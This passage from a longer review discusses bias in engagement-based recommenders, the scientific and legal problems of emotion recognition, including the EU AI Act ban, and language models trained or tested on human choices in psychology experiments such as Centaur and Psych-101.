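To test this, the researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. They attached random names to the recommendations to suggest the recommender's race and gender. In the rushed condition, people had five minutes and a fast countdown, while in the other they had 15 minutes. People with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and rushed people were 3.1 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the unrushed choices ranked own-group recommendations about one place higher than others, while one trained on the rushed choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

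A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. The men's choices showed no significant favouritism in either condition, but the algorithms still favoured the men's own group, by 1.9 places after unhurried choices and 3.3 after hurried ones. Ranking can magnify a small difference. If one group's films get clicks 18% of the time and another's 17.5%, and the system has no other information about them, it puts every film from the first group above every film from the second. A ranking can therefore be biased even when the bias in people's choices is too small to detect. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that hurrying made these men more biased.

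Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook. Participants shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post, while interviewers recorded where it appeared and the apparent race of its author. Among 662 US users, News Feed favoured posts by friends of the user's own race, even over other posts that the user wanted to see just as much. Posts by own-race friends in the bottom quarter of users' ratings ranked nearly as high as posts by other friends in the next quarter up. People You May Know, which suggests new friends, showed no detectable bias among 436 users. In India, the researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims.

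In a separate survey, users said they thought more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to interact with, which fits the theory. But the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that haste caused the difference. The theory also fits poorly with the Twitter audit, where users' considered answers favoured their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, unlike much favouritism by race or religion.

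### The case for watching instead of asking

Behavioural data has advantages over asking people what they want. Platforms have it for every user, while few people answer surveys or press a "not interested" button. People also tire of questions, give answers that sound good, or form a preference on the spot. Engagement also carries information about what people want. The posts that Facebook ranked higher were, on average, ones that participants in Agan and colleagues' study said they wanted more.

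The harm from engagement ranking is also uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the opposing political party over periods of up to three months. Those experiments could not detect slower effects, such as users learning to post angrier material because it spreads.

A platform can also use behaviour that involves more thought. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so return visits reflect the user's considered benefit better than the length of a visit does. Alternatively, the platform can survey a small sample of users to learn which kinds of engagement predict that someone wants to see more of the same, then rely on those signals for everyone else. This method is only as good as the survey, and the Twitter audit shows that giving people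 what they ask for can leave them with a one-sided feed.

### From six emotions to a set of labels

Emotion recognition software relies on an older psychological theory. In the late 1960s, the American psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues visited the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had had little contact with outsiders. They told each participant a short story, such as one about a person whose child had died, and asked which of two or three photographed faces matched it. People usually picked the face Ekman expected, but they had trouble telling fear from surprise.

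Ekman concluded that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise are basic emotions, meaning that they evolved, everyone has them, and each has a characteristic facial expression. People can hide or exaggerate these expressions to suit local customs, which Ekman called display rules. In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published a system for recording facial movements, such as a lowered brow, without naming any emotion.

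The six categories were convenient for machine learning, which needs a fixed list of labels. FER-2013, a widely used collection of about 36,000 small photographs, uses the six emotions plus "neutral". Its creators found the pictures by searching the web for emotion words. AffectNet, from 2017, adds contempt, and human annotators labelled about 440,000 of its faces. When two annotators labelled the same faces, they agreed only about 61% of the time. In both collections, the labels record how a face looked to someone else, and nobody asked the people in the photographs what they had been feeling.

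A typical classifier gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the choice rule. An output of "angry, 80%" therefore means roughly that an annotator would probably have labelled the picture "angry". Displaying this output as the person's emotion adds the assumption that people's faces show what they feel.

### How often angry people scowl

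In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on the assumption that emotions can be read from faces. According to a summary from the Waisman Center (2019), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. At other times they might cry, smile or widen their eyes, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives a figure of about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls.

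A system that treats scowls as anger can therefore miss anger and also report it where there is none. Suppose office workers are angry 5% of the time, and they scowl 25% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise. A camera that detects scowls perfectly will miss three quarters of the angry moments. Because workers are not angry 95% of the time, only about 21% of the scowls it detects will come from someone who is angry.

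Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* describes a study in which Barrett and colleagues analysed photographs of professional actors portraying emotional situations. The actors used a variety of faces for the same emotion and similar faces for different ones, instead of sticking to the expected face for each. Actors want an audience to understand them, so one would expect their expressions to be clearer than most people's.

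Defenders of basic emotions have replied that expressions can be linked to emotions without always accompanying them. In 2021 Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined earlier laboratory studies and found that people showed the full predicted expression about 13% of the time, or 23% counting partial ones. They concluded that emotions do not reliably produce these expressions. Zachary Witkower and colleagues answered that the same results show a reliable link, because the expressions appear far more often than they would if they were unrelated to emotion.

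The two sides mean different things by "reliable". A correlation clearly above zero supports the theory that emotions affect the face, but inferring one employee's emotions from camera footage requires a much stronger one. The same meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it, so one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

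In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to identify 16 types of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries. They found that similar expressions tend to appear in similar situations around the world, which counts against the view that expressions are mostly local conventions. But the network had learned its categories from human annotators, and the study compared faces with situations such as weddings and fireworks rather than with what people reported feeling.

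### Multimodal language models

Many language models now accept images and video, so companies no longer need special software to label the emotion on a face. In 2025 Benjamin Nelson and colleagues tested three of these models on NimStim, a set of photographs of actors posing emotions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did about as well as people at naming the intended emotion. Models did worse on video, where the best of 20 scored only about 39% for emotion recognition on MME-Emotion, a 2025 test built from more than 6,000 clips.

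Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, which may well do better on both tests. But even a perfect score on posed photographs would show only that a model can identify the face an actor makes when asked to look angry. Much of the evidence against reading emotions from faces concerns faces alone, whereas a language model can also use the situation and the person's words. A test of whether this context helps would have to compare the model's answers with what the people in the videos felt.

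### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the science, including that expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban is limited to work and education mainly because of the imbalance of power there.

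The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, so it does not stop an employer from using software that judges the tone of written messages. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also distinguish between recording an expression and interpreting it. Software may count how often a news presenter smiles, but concluding that the presenter is happy is emotion recognition. Detecting a driver's tiredness is allowed because tiredness is a physical state.

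Job applicants and prospective students have the same protection as employees and enrolled students. Under this rule, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its workers'. The exceptions are narrow. An employer may use a system that helps an autistic worker understand colleagues' emotions, but not one that looks for burnout. An employer may measure stress only where stress would create a specific danger, such as around dangerous machinery, and may not then use the data to judge performance. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that some cases remain unclear, such as software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions.

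The ban was still in force in late 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change to the text, shows no change to the ban. In most other settings, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. The rules for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Duties to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition have applied since 2 August 2026.

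Enforcement has only just begun. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that the Danish regulator had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, including some in telemarketing. Earlier, in 2022, Hungary's regulator found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by analysing the emotions in customers' and employees' voices, and ordered it to stop.

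The law treats the same inference differently depending on where it is made, although a scowl is no better evidence of anger in a shop than in an office. The different treatment makes sense if the aim is to protect people who can't easily refuse, but allowing a system elsewhere doesn't show that it works.

### Checking the inference

A company that suspects its platform's recommendations are wrong can ask users. With only one extra question per tweet, the Twitter audit found that people did not want the political posts the ranking selected for them. Their answers were also imperfect, but they gave the researchers a second measure to check the ranking against. Users can also correct a recommender without being asked, by blocking a topic or leaving the platform.

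Developers usually test an emotion classifier by setting aside some of the labelled faces and counting how often its answers match the labels, without a second measure of emotion. In the office example, annotators might label every scowl "angry". A classifier that learned to do the same would score 100%, although about 79% of the people scowling were not angry. Hiring more annotators would make the labels more consistent, but they would still be judging emotion from the same faces.

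To discover the error, a developer would have to film people in ordinary situations and ask them soon afterwards what they had felt. Such reports can be mistaken or dishonest, particularly if an employer is asking. But comparing the classifier's output with them could show where it is wrong about what people felt, which testing it against its own labels cannot do.

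## Models trained on the results of psychology experiments

Researchers now train flexible models on large collections of results from psychology experiments and use them to predict what other people will do. A company that ranks posts or labels faces seldom knows what its users had in mind or what else they could have done. Psychologists know much more about the decisions in their experiments, because they set the options, the information and the payments, and they record every choice. With a flexible model, the designer no longer has to commit in advance to one formula for how people decide, such as the choice rule or hyperbolic discounting. But the model needs a lot of data, and it may predict behavior well without showing the reasons for it.

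### Predicting choices between gambles

Much of this work began with choices between gambles, because a few numbers describe a gamble completely. A typical problem offers $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4, and the model predicts what share of people will choose the $3.

When data is scarce, psychological theory does far better at this than machine learning alone. The strongest theory in recent competitions is a cognitive model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), by Ido Erev and colleagues. In BEAST, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B when

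(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + *e* > 0.

The first bracket is the difference between the person's best estimates of each gamble's average payoff, and *e* is random error. The second bracket comes from imagining how each gamble might turn out. People do this in several biased ways, such as expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, or avoiding the gamble they are more likely to regret immediately.

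In 2017 Ori Plonsky and colleagues gave the components of BEAST to machine-learning programs as extra inputs. Most of the programs did worse than BEAST, but a random forest, which averages the answers of many simple decision trees, did slightly better. Adding BEAST's prediction as another input helped more. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) compared BEAST as a source of inputs with older theories, including two versions of prospect theory. The researchers advise anyone with limited data to start from the theory that predicts best. For programs built from decision trees, the theory's error matters less than whether its predictions distinguish between different problems. For example, if a theory always predicts 20 points too high, the program can learn to subtract 20.

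In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) generated about 100,000 new problems, used the theory BEAST to predict what people would choose in each, and trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions. They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a smaller set of real people's choices. The network's predictions therefore started close to BEAST's and moved away from them where people chose differently.

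The table compares these methods on a 2015 competition with only 90 problems. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Neural network given only the payoffs and probabilities | 27 |
| BEAST alone | 10 |
| Random forest given BEAST's components | 9 |
| Combination of programs that also used BEAST's prediction | 8 |
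| Neural network first trained on BEAST's predictions | 7 |

To find out whether theory still helps when data is plentiful, Bourgin and colleagues collected a much larger dataset, choices13k. It has 13,006 problems, each answered by about 16 people on Mechanical Turk. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, starting from BEAST cut the network's typical error from 20 points to 13. With all the training data, the error was 9.7 points with or without BEAST. The theory had made up for missing data, and with enough data the network could learn nearly all of the same patterns without it.

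The method also extends to gambles described in words. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) trained models first on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST, then on real choices between written descriptions.

### Using networks to compare theories

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 of the roughly 13,000 problems to test which psychological assumptions fit people's choices. They built each assumption into the structure of a neural network, then trained the network to find the best theory that satisfied it.

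The simplest version followed expected utility theory. It valued a gamble at

*V* = Σ *u*(*x*) × *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each payoff *x* and the network learned the curve *u*. It then put the values of the two gambles into the choice rule. Other versions had more freedom. One also learned how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory, and the least restricted could use any information about either gamble.

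| Assumption | Problems where the model predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned curve for payoffs | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with learned curves for payoffs and probabilities | 82.3% |
| No restriction | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |

The biggest improvement came from dropping the assumption that a gamble's value is independent of the alternatives, because people valued a gamble differently depending on what else they could choose. Reward models for chatbots make the same assumption about answers, since they give each answer one score whatever the rater compared it with. Choices between gambles can't show how much this assumption matters for chatbot answers, but they are a reason to test it.

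The unrestricted network predicted best of the three, but it was hard to interpret and needed a lot of data. Peterson and colleagues therefore examined where simpler theories went wrong and built a "mixture of theories". It has two curves for payoffs, one loss-averse, and two for probabilities, one giving extra weight to unlikely events. The features of a problem, such as its best and worst outcomes, determine how much each curve counts. If every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of the other, the model skips the curves and predicts that a small, fixed share of choices will be mistakes.

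This model predicted choices on new problems about as well as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. Basing it on theory also made it something people can read and test. Loss aversion, for example, fits some kinds of problem much better than others. All of these results come from one format and one large group of online workers, so a model that does well on these gambles may not transfer to another collection.

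### Centaur and Psych-101

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in text, not just those involving gambles. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, on the results of psychology experiments and called the new model Centaur.

The training data, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The researchers rewrote each participant's session by hand as one long text. In an experiment about gardening, for example, the text explains that different trees suit different gardens and that participants press one key to accept a tree and another to reject it. It then lists, for each tree, its features, the key the participant pressed and the points they got. Other experiments test memory, learning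 and planning. Most participants came from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, and the dataset leaves out experiments that can't be written as text.

Changing all 70 billion parameters would have been expensive, so Binz and colleagues left them fixed and added small adapters. In an ordinary layer of the network, a table of numbers **W** turns the input **X** into **XW**. With an adapter, the output is

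**Y** = **XW** + α**XL**₁**L**₂,

where α sets how much the adapter counts and training changes only **L**₁ and **L**₂. If **W** has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. With a rank of 8, the setting used for Centaur, **L**₁ has 8 columns and **L**₂ has 8 rows, so together they hold only 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training counted errors only where a participant had responded, so Centaur learned to predict choices and not to write instructions.

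The researchers held out 10% of the participants for testing. For each choice, they took the probability Centaur had assigned to the person's actual choice, based on everything earlier in the session, and averaged the negative logarithms. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of 14 existing cognitive and statistical models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person made. Centaur beat the existing models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had one to compare it with.

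The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because the existing models used the same settings, such as one learning rate, for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier in the session. Psychologists often fit these settings to each individual.

### New stories, structures and subjects

Predicting new people in a familiar experiment is easier than predicting behaviour in a new one. Binz and colleagues tried three increasingly large changes.

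| Experiment | What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the two-step task, a first choice makes some second choices more likely, and only the second brings a reward. The task distinguishes people who repeat whatever worked last time from people who plan ahead. Psych-101 includes versions in which spaceships travel to planets, while the test used magic carpets. Maggie's farm is a three-option "bandit" task, in which people choose repeatedly between options and learn from experience how much reward each gives. Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three.

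The cognitive model was a weak baseline on Maggie's farm. It scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options, and its settings came from a two-option task. The comparison with Llama is more informative because it shows that training on other experiments helped. Training also helped in logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101. In one of six other unfamiliar experiments, the gain over Llama was too small to be statistically clear.

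Centaur was also tested without a record of human choices to follow, with its own choices fed back to it. This is a harder test than predicting one choice at a time, because a small error can affect everything that follows. In a two-option bandit task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. In the two-step task, some of its simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated what had worked, and some did both, as real participants do.

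### A model without a mechanism

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) value Psych-101 as a resource but object that predicting behavior successfully does not explain it. They also argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human minds and behaves very implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, say that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They contrast it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-running attempts to build a working theory of the whole mind. These theories specify mechanisms, so some results would count against them. For example, both would be in trouble if people remembered a long list of words better than a short one. Researchers could train a model like Centaur on such results, and it would probably fit them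 as well as it fits real ones.

Binz and colleagues report an experiment in which participants had to predict another player's moves in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other player was human but only 35% when it was an artificial agent, and people had shown a similar gap, so training had made Centaur more like people in particular. But Orr and colleagues' objection is about what the method could fit, and the same training could presumably have produced a model that predicts the artificial agent well.

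Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. Memorisation seems less likely than that ratio suggests, because fine-tuning adjusted only about 100 million of the parameters and the tests used people whose choices were not in the training data. Their objection that Centaur and the participants were not quite doing the same experiment is harder to answer. Many of the original participants looked at pictures or had to react quickly, while Centaur received a written version that nobody gave to people.

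In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against an "ascription fallacy": explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in humans. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but a theory of flapping wings doesn't explain how an aeroplane flies. In the two-step task, they found that other language models, given a description of the task's structure but no training on it, could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur. Some of the remaining differences were not statistically significant. A good fit on this task is therefore weak evidence that Centaur learned something special about human planning.

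### Taking away the instructions

If Centaur uses the same information people use, it should do badly when that information is missing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with a false instruction to always press J, or removed everything except the list of keys the participant had pressed.

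Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the false ones, and on two when it was given only the list of keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and does not truly understand instructions.

The three changes don't support this conclusion equally. Without its instructions, the gardening experiment's text still records each tree, response and reward, so a careful reader could work out the task. The instruction to press J contradicts the rest of the text, in which the participant presses other keys too. Ignoring it helps a program predict this participant's next response, but a program simulating a new person who had received the instruction should take it into account. The list of keys is better evidence of a shortcut because it contains nothing about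 the task. But Centaur did worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

### Smaller models and masked experiments

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, August 2026) tested the shortcut explanation on many more experiments. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They used base models because post-training tends to make a model's behaviour less like people's.

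Model size made little difference on familiar experiments. Eight models that the researchers could compare directly scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants, and a reproduction of Centaur with 70 billion parameters scored 0.524. Matching that reproduction took about 3 billion parameters with adapters of rank 8, as in Centaur, but 0.6 billion were enough with a rank of 32 or more.

Oh and Gobet took 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201, a newer collection about 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. The same eight models scored from 0.788 to 1.033 on these experiments, and larger ones did better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best base model, which had 14 billion parameters and no training on psychology data. For a new kind of experiment, a larger general model may therefore be a better choice than a small fine-tuned one.

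Oh and Gobet then removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

*R* = (ln *k* − score after removal) / (ln *k* − original score),

where *k* is the number of possible responses and ln *k* is the score for guessing. Suppose that a model scores 0.44 on a choice between two options, and 0.48 once the instructions are gone. Then *R* = (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44) = 0.84. A negative *R* means that the model has become worse than guessing.

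| What the model received | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices and the layout of each trial, with the stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Past choices and the permitted responses | −0.26 |

To mask the stimuli and feedback, the researchers replaced details with vague phrases, such as "a shape" for a small white triangle. This step accounts for 75.7% of the total loss in going from the full text to past choices alone, while removing the instructions accounts for 12.5% and removing the layout for 11.7%. The small effect of removing instructions agrees with Liu and Ding's results. But the strongest version of the shortcut criticism is that past choices are enough for the models to predict the next one, and if that were true, masking the rest would have made little difference.

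Shuffling the order of the trials gives further evidence. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, so the order of earlier trials should not matter, and shuffling them barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, each offer of money now or later depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions.

These results support only limited conclusions. The models had trained on complete texts, so the unfamiliar vague phrases could have misled them as well as depriving them of information. That may be why they fell below chance, since a model with no useful information could still match chance by guessing. A model trained only on past choices might do better, and in a few experiments past choices did predict well. The models may also use the stimuli differently from people, having learned reliable links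 between what people see and what they choose without anything resembling the mental process in between.

### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect model of people would make errors, because the same person can respond differently to the same problem. The noise ceiling is the best prediction that any model could achieve, given this randomness. Take someone who picks A over B 73% of the time. A perfect model predicts 73% every time, and its average score is

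−0.73 × ln 0.73 − 0.27 × ln 0.27 ≈ 0.58.

A theory that scores 0.60 on this person's choices has almost nothing left to explain, although 0.60 looks poor beside the 0.69 for guessing.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling by asking the same question many times, but this is difficult when people learn as they go. The ceiling also depends on what information the model has. Binz and colleagues estimated it in the usual way for the choices13k gambles and for an experiment on choosing between money now and later. Centaur exceeded this estimate because it could use patterns across a person's earlier choices. When it had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the existing cognitive models and reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling. Much of Centaur's advantage in these two experiments therefore came from using the person's earlier choices.

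Oh and Gobet propose using their small models to estimate noise ceilings. If a network predicts choices that a theory gets wrong, those choices are not random and the theory is incomplete. For this to work, the network has to use the information in the experiment, which is why the masking results matter, but it doesn't have to think like a person. The estimates are trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

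A trained network can only show that people are *at least* this predictable. Models of very different sizes reached nearly the same score, which suggests a real limit, but they all used similar networks, the same data and the same kind of training. The score also improved each time Oh and Gobet doubled the training data for their largest model, by 0.016 at first and still by 0.008 at the last doubling.

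Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to improve a theory. In the experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which ones each of four experts approved of. The experts were listed from most to least reliable. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the explanation that people count the approvals and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This explanation fitted the data better than the original study's theories, but not as well as Centaur. It scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better.

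The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted but the new theory did not. In one of them, the first and fourth experts approved of product A, while the second, third and fourth approved of B. Counting approvals favours B by 3 to 2, but the participant chose A. The best-expert strategy instead weights the approvals by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best expert to worst, so A wins by 1.125 to 0.875. Binz and colleagues replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. Here, the average favours A when the weight on the best-expert strategy is above 0.8. The revised theory fits on one line and scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

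### What prediction can show about the mind

If a model predicts people's choices better than a theory does, the theory is incomplete. But the model's accuracy doesn't show which mechanism people use, because many different mechanisms can produce the same choices, just as opposite values can in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) say that before researchers treat a language model as an explanation of human thought, they should also check that the version of the task given to the model keeps whatever made the original informative. They should then state a linking hypothesis about what in the model corresponds to what they measured in people. A different linking hypothesis can lead to a different conclusion about the same model. For their linking hypothesis, Binz and colleagues assumed that people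 take longer when a choice is more uncertain, and they found that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions matched response times better than the cognitive models' did.

Researchers should compare the model with people mainly in the conditions where theories predict different results, since a good average fit can hide a failure there. Finally, they should compare several models, or remove parts of one, to find out what the match with people depends on. Oh and Gobet do this by masking information the model receives. Shah and colleagues would also disable components inside the network, to test whether its behaviour changes as a theory predicts.

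Da Pelo and colleagues use a different checklist, the Minimal Cognitive Grid. Its criteria are how closely a system's design follows the structure of the mind, how many tasks the system can handle, and how closely its performance matches people's. A system like Centaur can do well on performance and generality while its structure has little to do with any theory of the mind.

A model can also perform a task well without predicting how people perform it. *S1CogBench* (Hou, November 2026) tested seven freely available models, including Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters, on 24 psychological tasks. In a card-sorting task where the rule changes without warning, a model called Nox chose correctly most often, 32% of the time, but predicted people's choices worse than guessing. Minitaur predicted people best, though only slightly better than guessing. The ranking by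 correct choices depended partly on how Hou turned the models' probabilities into actions. When every model took its most likely option, Minitaur also chose correctly most often.

Hou's results for a two-option bandit task show that a model can predict people well on average and still behave differently from them. Psychologists designed the task to measure how much more people explore when they have more choices left, and so more time to use what they learn. Minitaur, which was trained on data from other participants in the same experiment, predicted people's choices well, scoring 0.41 against 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). But when it made its own choices, the number of choices left affected it less than it affected people.

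## What language models expect people to do

Centaur was built to predict human choices, but general language models also pick up expectations about people from their training text. Researchers can measure these expectations by asking a model what people will do in a situation where the researchers already know how people actually behave.

### Predicting choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 9,831 problems from the choices13k collection of gambles. Depending on the version of the task, a model had to predict which gamble a person would choose, predict what share of people would choose each one, or make the choice itself as a simulated participant.

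The researchers compared the answers with a simple standard, expected value, which is the average payoff if someone could take a gamble many times. In a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, the gamble has the higher expected value (0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200), so a program that goes by expected value predicts that everyone will take it. When Kahneman and Tversky offered people this choice in 1979, using Israeli pounds, 80% took the certain 3,000. The 1992 version of prospect theory correctly predicts this preference. With payoffs in thousands, the certain payoff has a value of 3^0.88 = 2.63. The 80% chance has a weight of only about 0.61, so the gamble has a value of 0.61 × 4^0.88, or about 2.06.

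When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the choice that maximises expected value. People's real choices correlated with it at 0.48. GPT-4o therefore predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems, while people favoured it in about 74%.

Part of this gap could come from asking the model to name one gamble, which turns a 60:40 split into 100:0. But the results were similar when the models estimated the share of people who would choose each gamble. Reasoning made the predictions more idealised without making them much more accurate. For GPT-4-Turbo, it raised the correlation with expected value from 0.41 to 0.93, but the correlation with people's choices only from 0.60 to 0.64. Without reasoning, the model sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. The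 researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people were.

"More rational" here means closer to maximizing expected value, which is a narrow standard. Someone who takes the certain $3,000 may value the first thousand dollars more than the fourth, which is consistent with expected utility theory. The models therefore underestimated people's ordinary caution as well as their mistakes.

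### Reading other people's choices

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem of inferring what someone likes from what they chose. They used 47 decisions from an earlier psychology experiment, in which a person chose between sets of sweets. Choosing one sweet over a bag of two others is stronger evidence of liking it than choosing it when nothing else was on offer. The experiment's participants had ranked the decisions by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet.

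People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a program that assumes others choose rationally, apart from some noise, and at 0.97 with GPT-4o's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, people's rankings matched the rational program's slightly less closely. GPT-4o's ranking then correlated at 0.87 with people's but at most 0.74 with the rational programs', so it partly shared people's departures from the rational programs' rankings.

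People, then, interpret each other's choices as more rational than they really are, and GPT-4o did the same. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why a simulated person can seem lifelike to a reader while behaving unlike real people. They also cite evidence that when people predict how others will gamble, they expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than others are. But they didn't ask people to predict the gambles in this study, so it can't show whether the models idealise people more than people idealise each other.

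### What later tests found

Most later tests examine which gambles models choose for themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. The leading reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem before answering, chose almost entirely by expected value, with correlations between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. However, the test was based on only three pairs of gambles, which were of a kind that brings out people's departures from expected value. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference between models.

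Newer models' choices depend on risk as well as expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when the gamble had a higher expected value than the certain option, and 3% of the time when it had a lower one. When the two were equal, it took the gamble only 28% of the time. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose, as people do. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of a gamble's expected value for certainty when that value was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million.

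A model could make its own choices by expected value and still correctly predict that people don't. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested models' predictions of people directly, using records of economic games and a personality survey. When leading general models predicted people one at a time, their answers varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's, compared with 93% for Centaur. Of these general models, Claude Opus 5 came closest to people's average answers, but its answers varied the least.

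Most general models did better when asked to describe the whole population in a single answer than when predicting one person at a time. For opening moves in the games, GPT-5.6 Sol's average error fell from 25 to 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. A model can therefore have fairly good information about how much people differ without using it to make individual predictions.

### How many steps ahead people think

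Guessing games test a different assumption, about how far people reason about each other. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, they average 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all work that out and pick 33, the best guess is 22, and after another step it is 15. If everyone reasons without limit and expects the others to do the same, they all pick 0, but a player who picks 0 against ordinary people will usually lose.

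In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models the rules of earlier experiments with people and described the opponents. Students in one of those experiments had guessed 36.7 on average. The table shows what the models guessed against 17 such students, and the student average that would make each guess exactly right.

| Model | Average guess | Students' average that would make it right |
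|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 4 |

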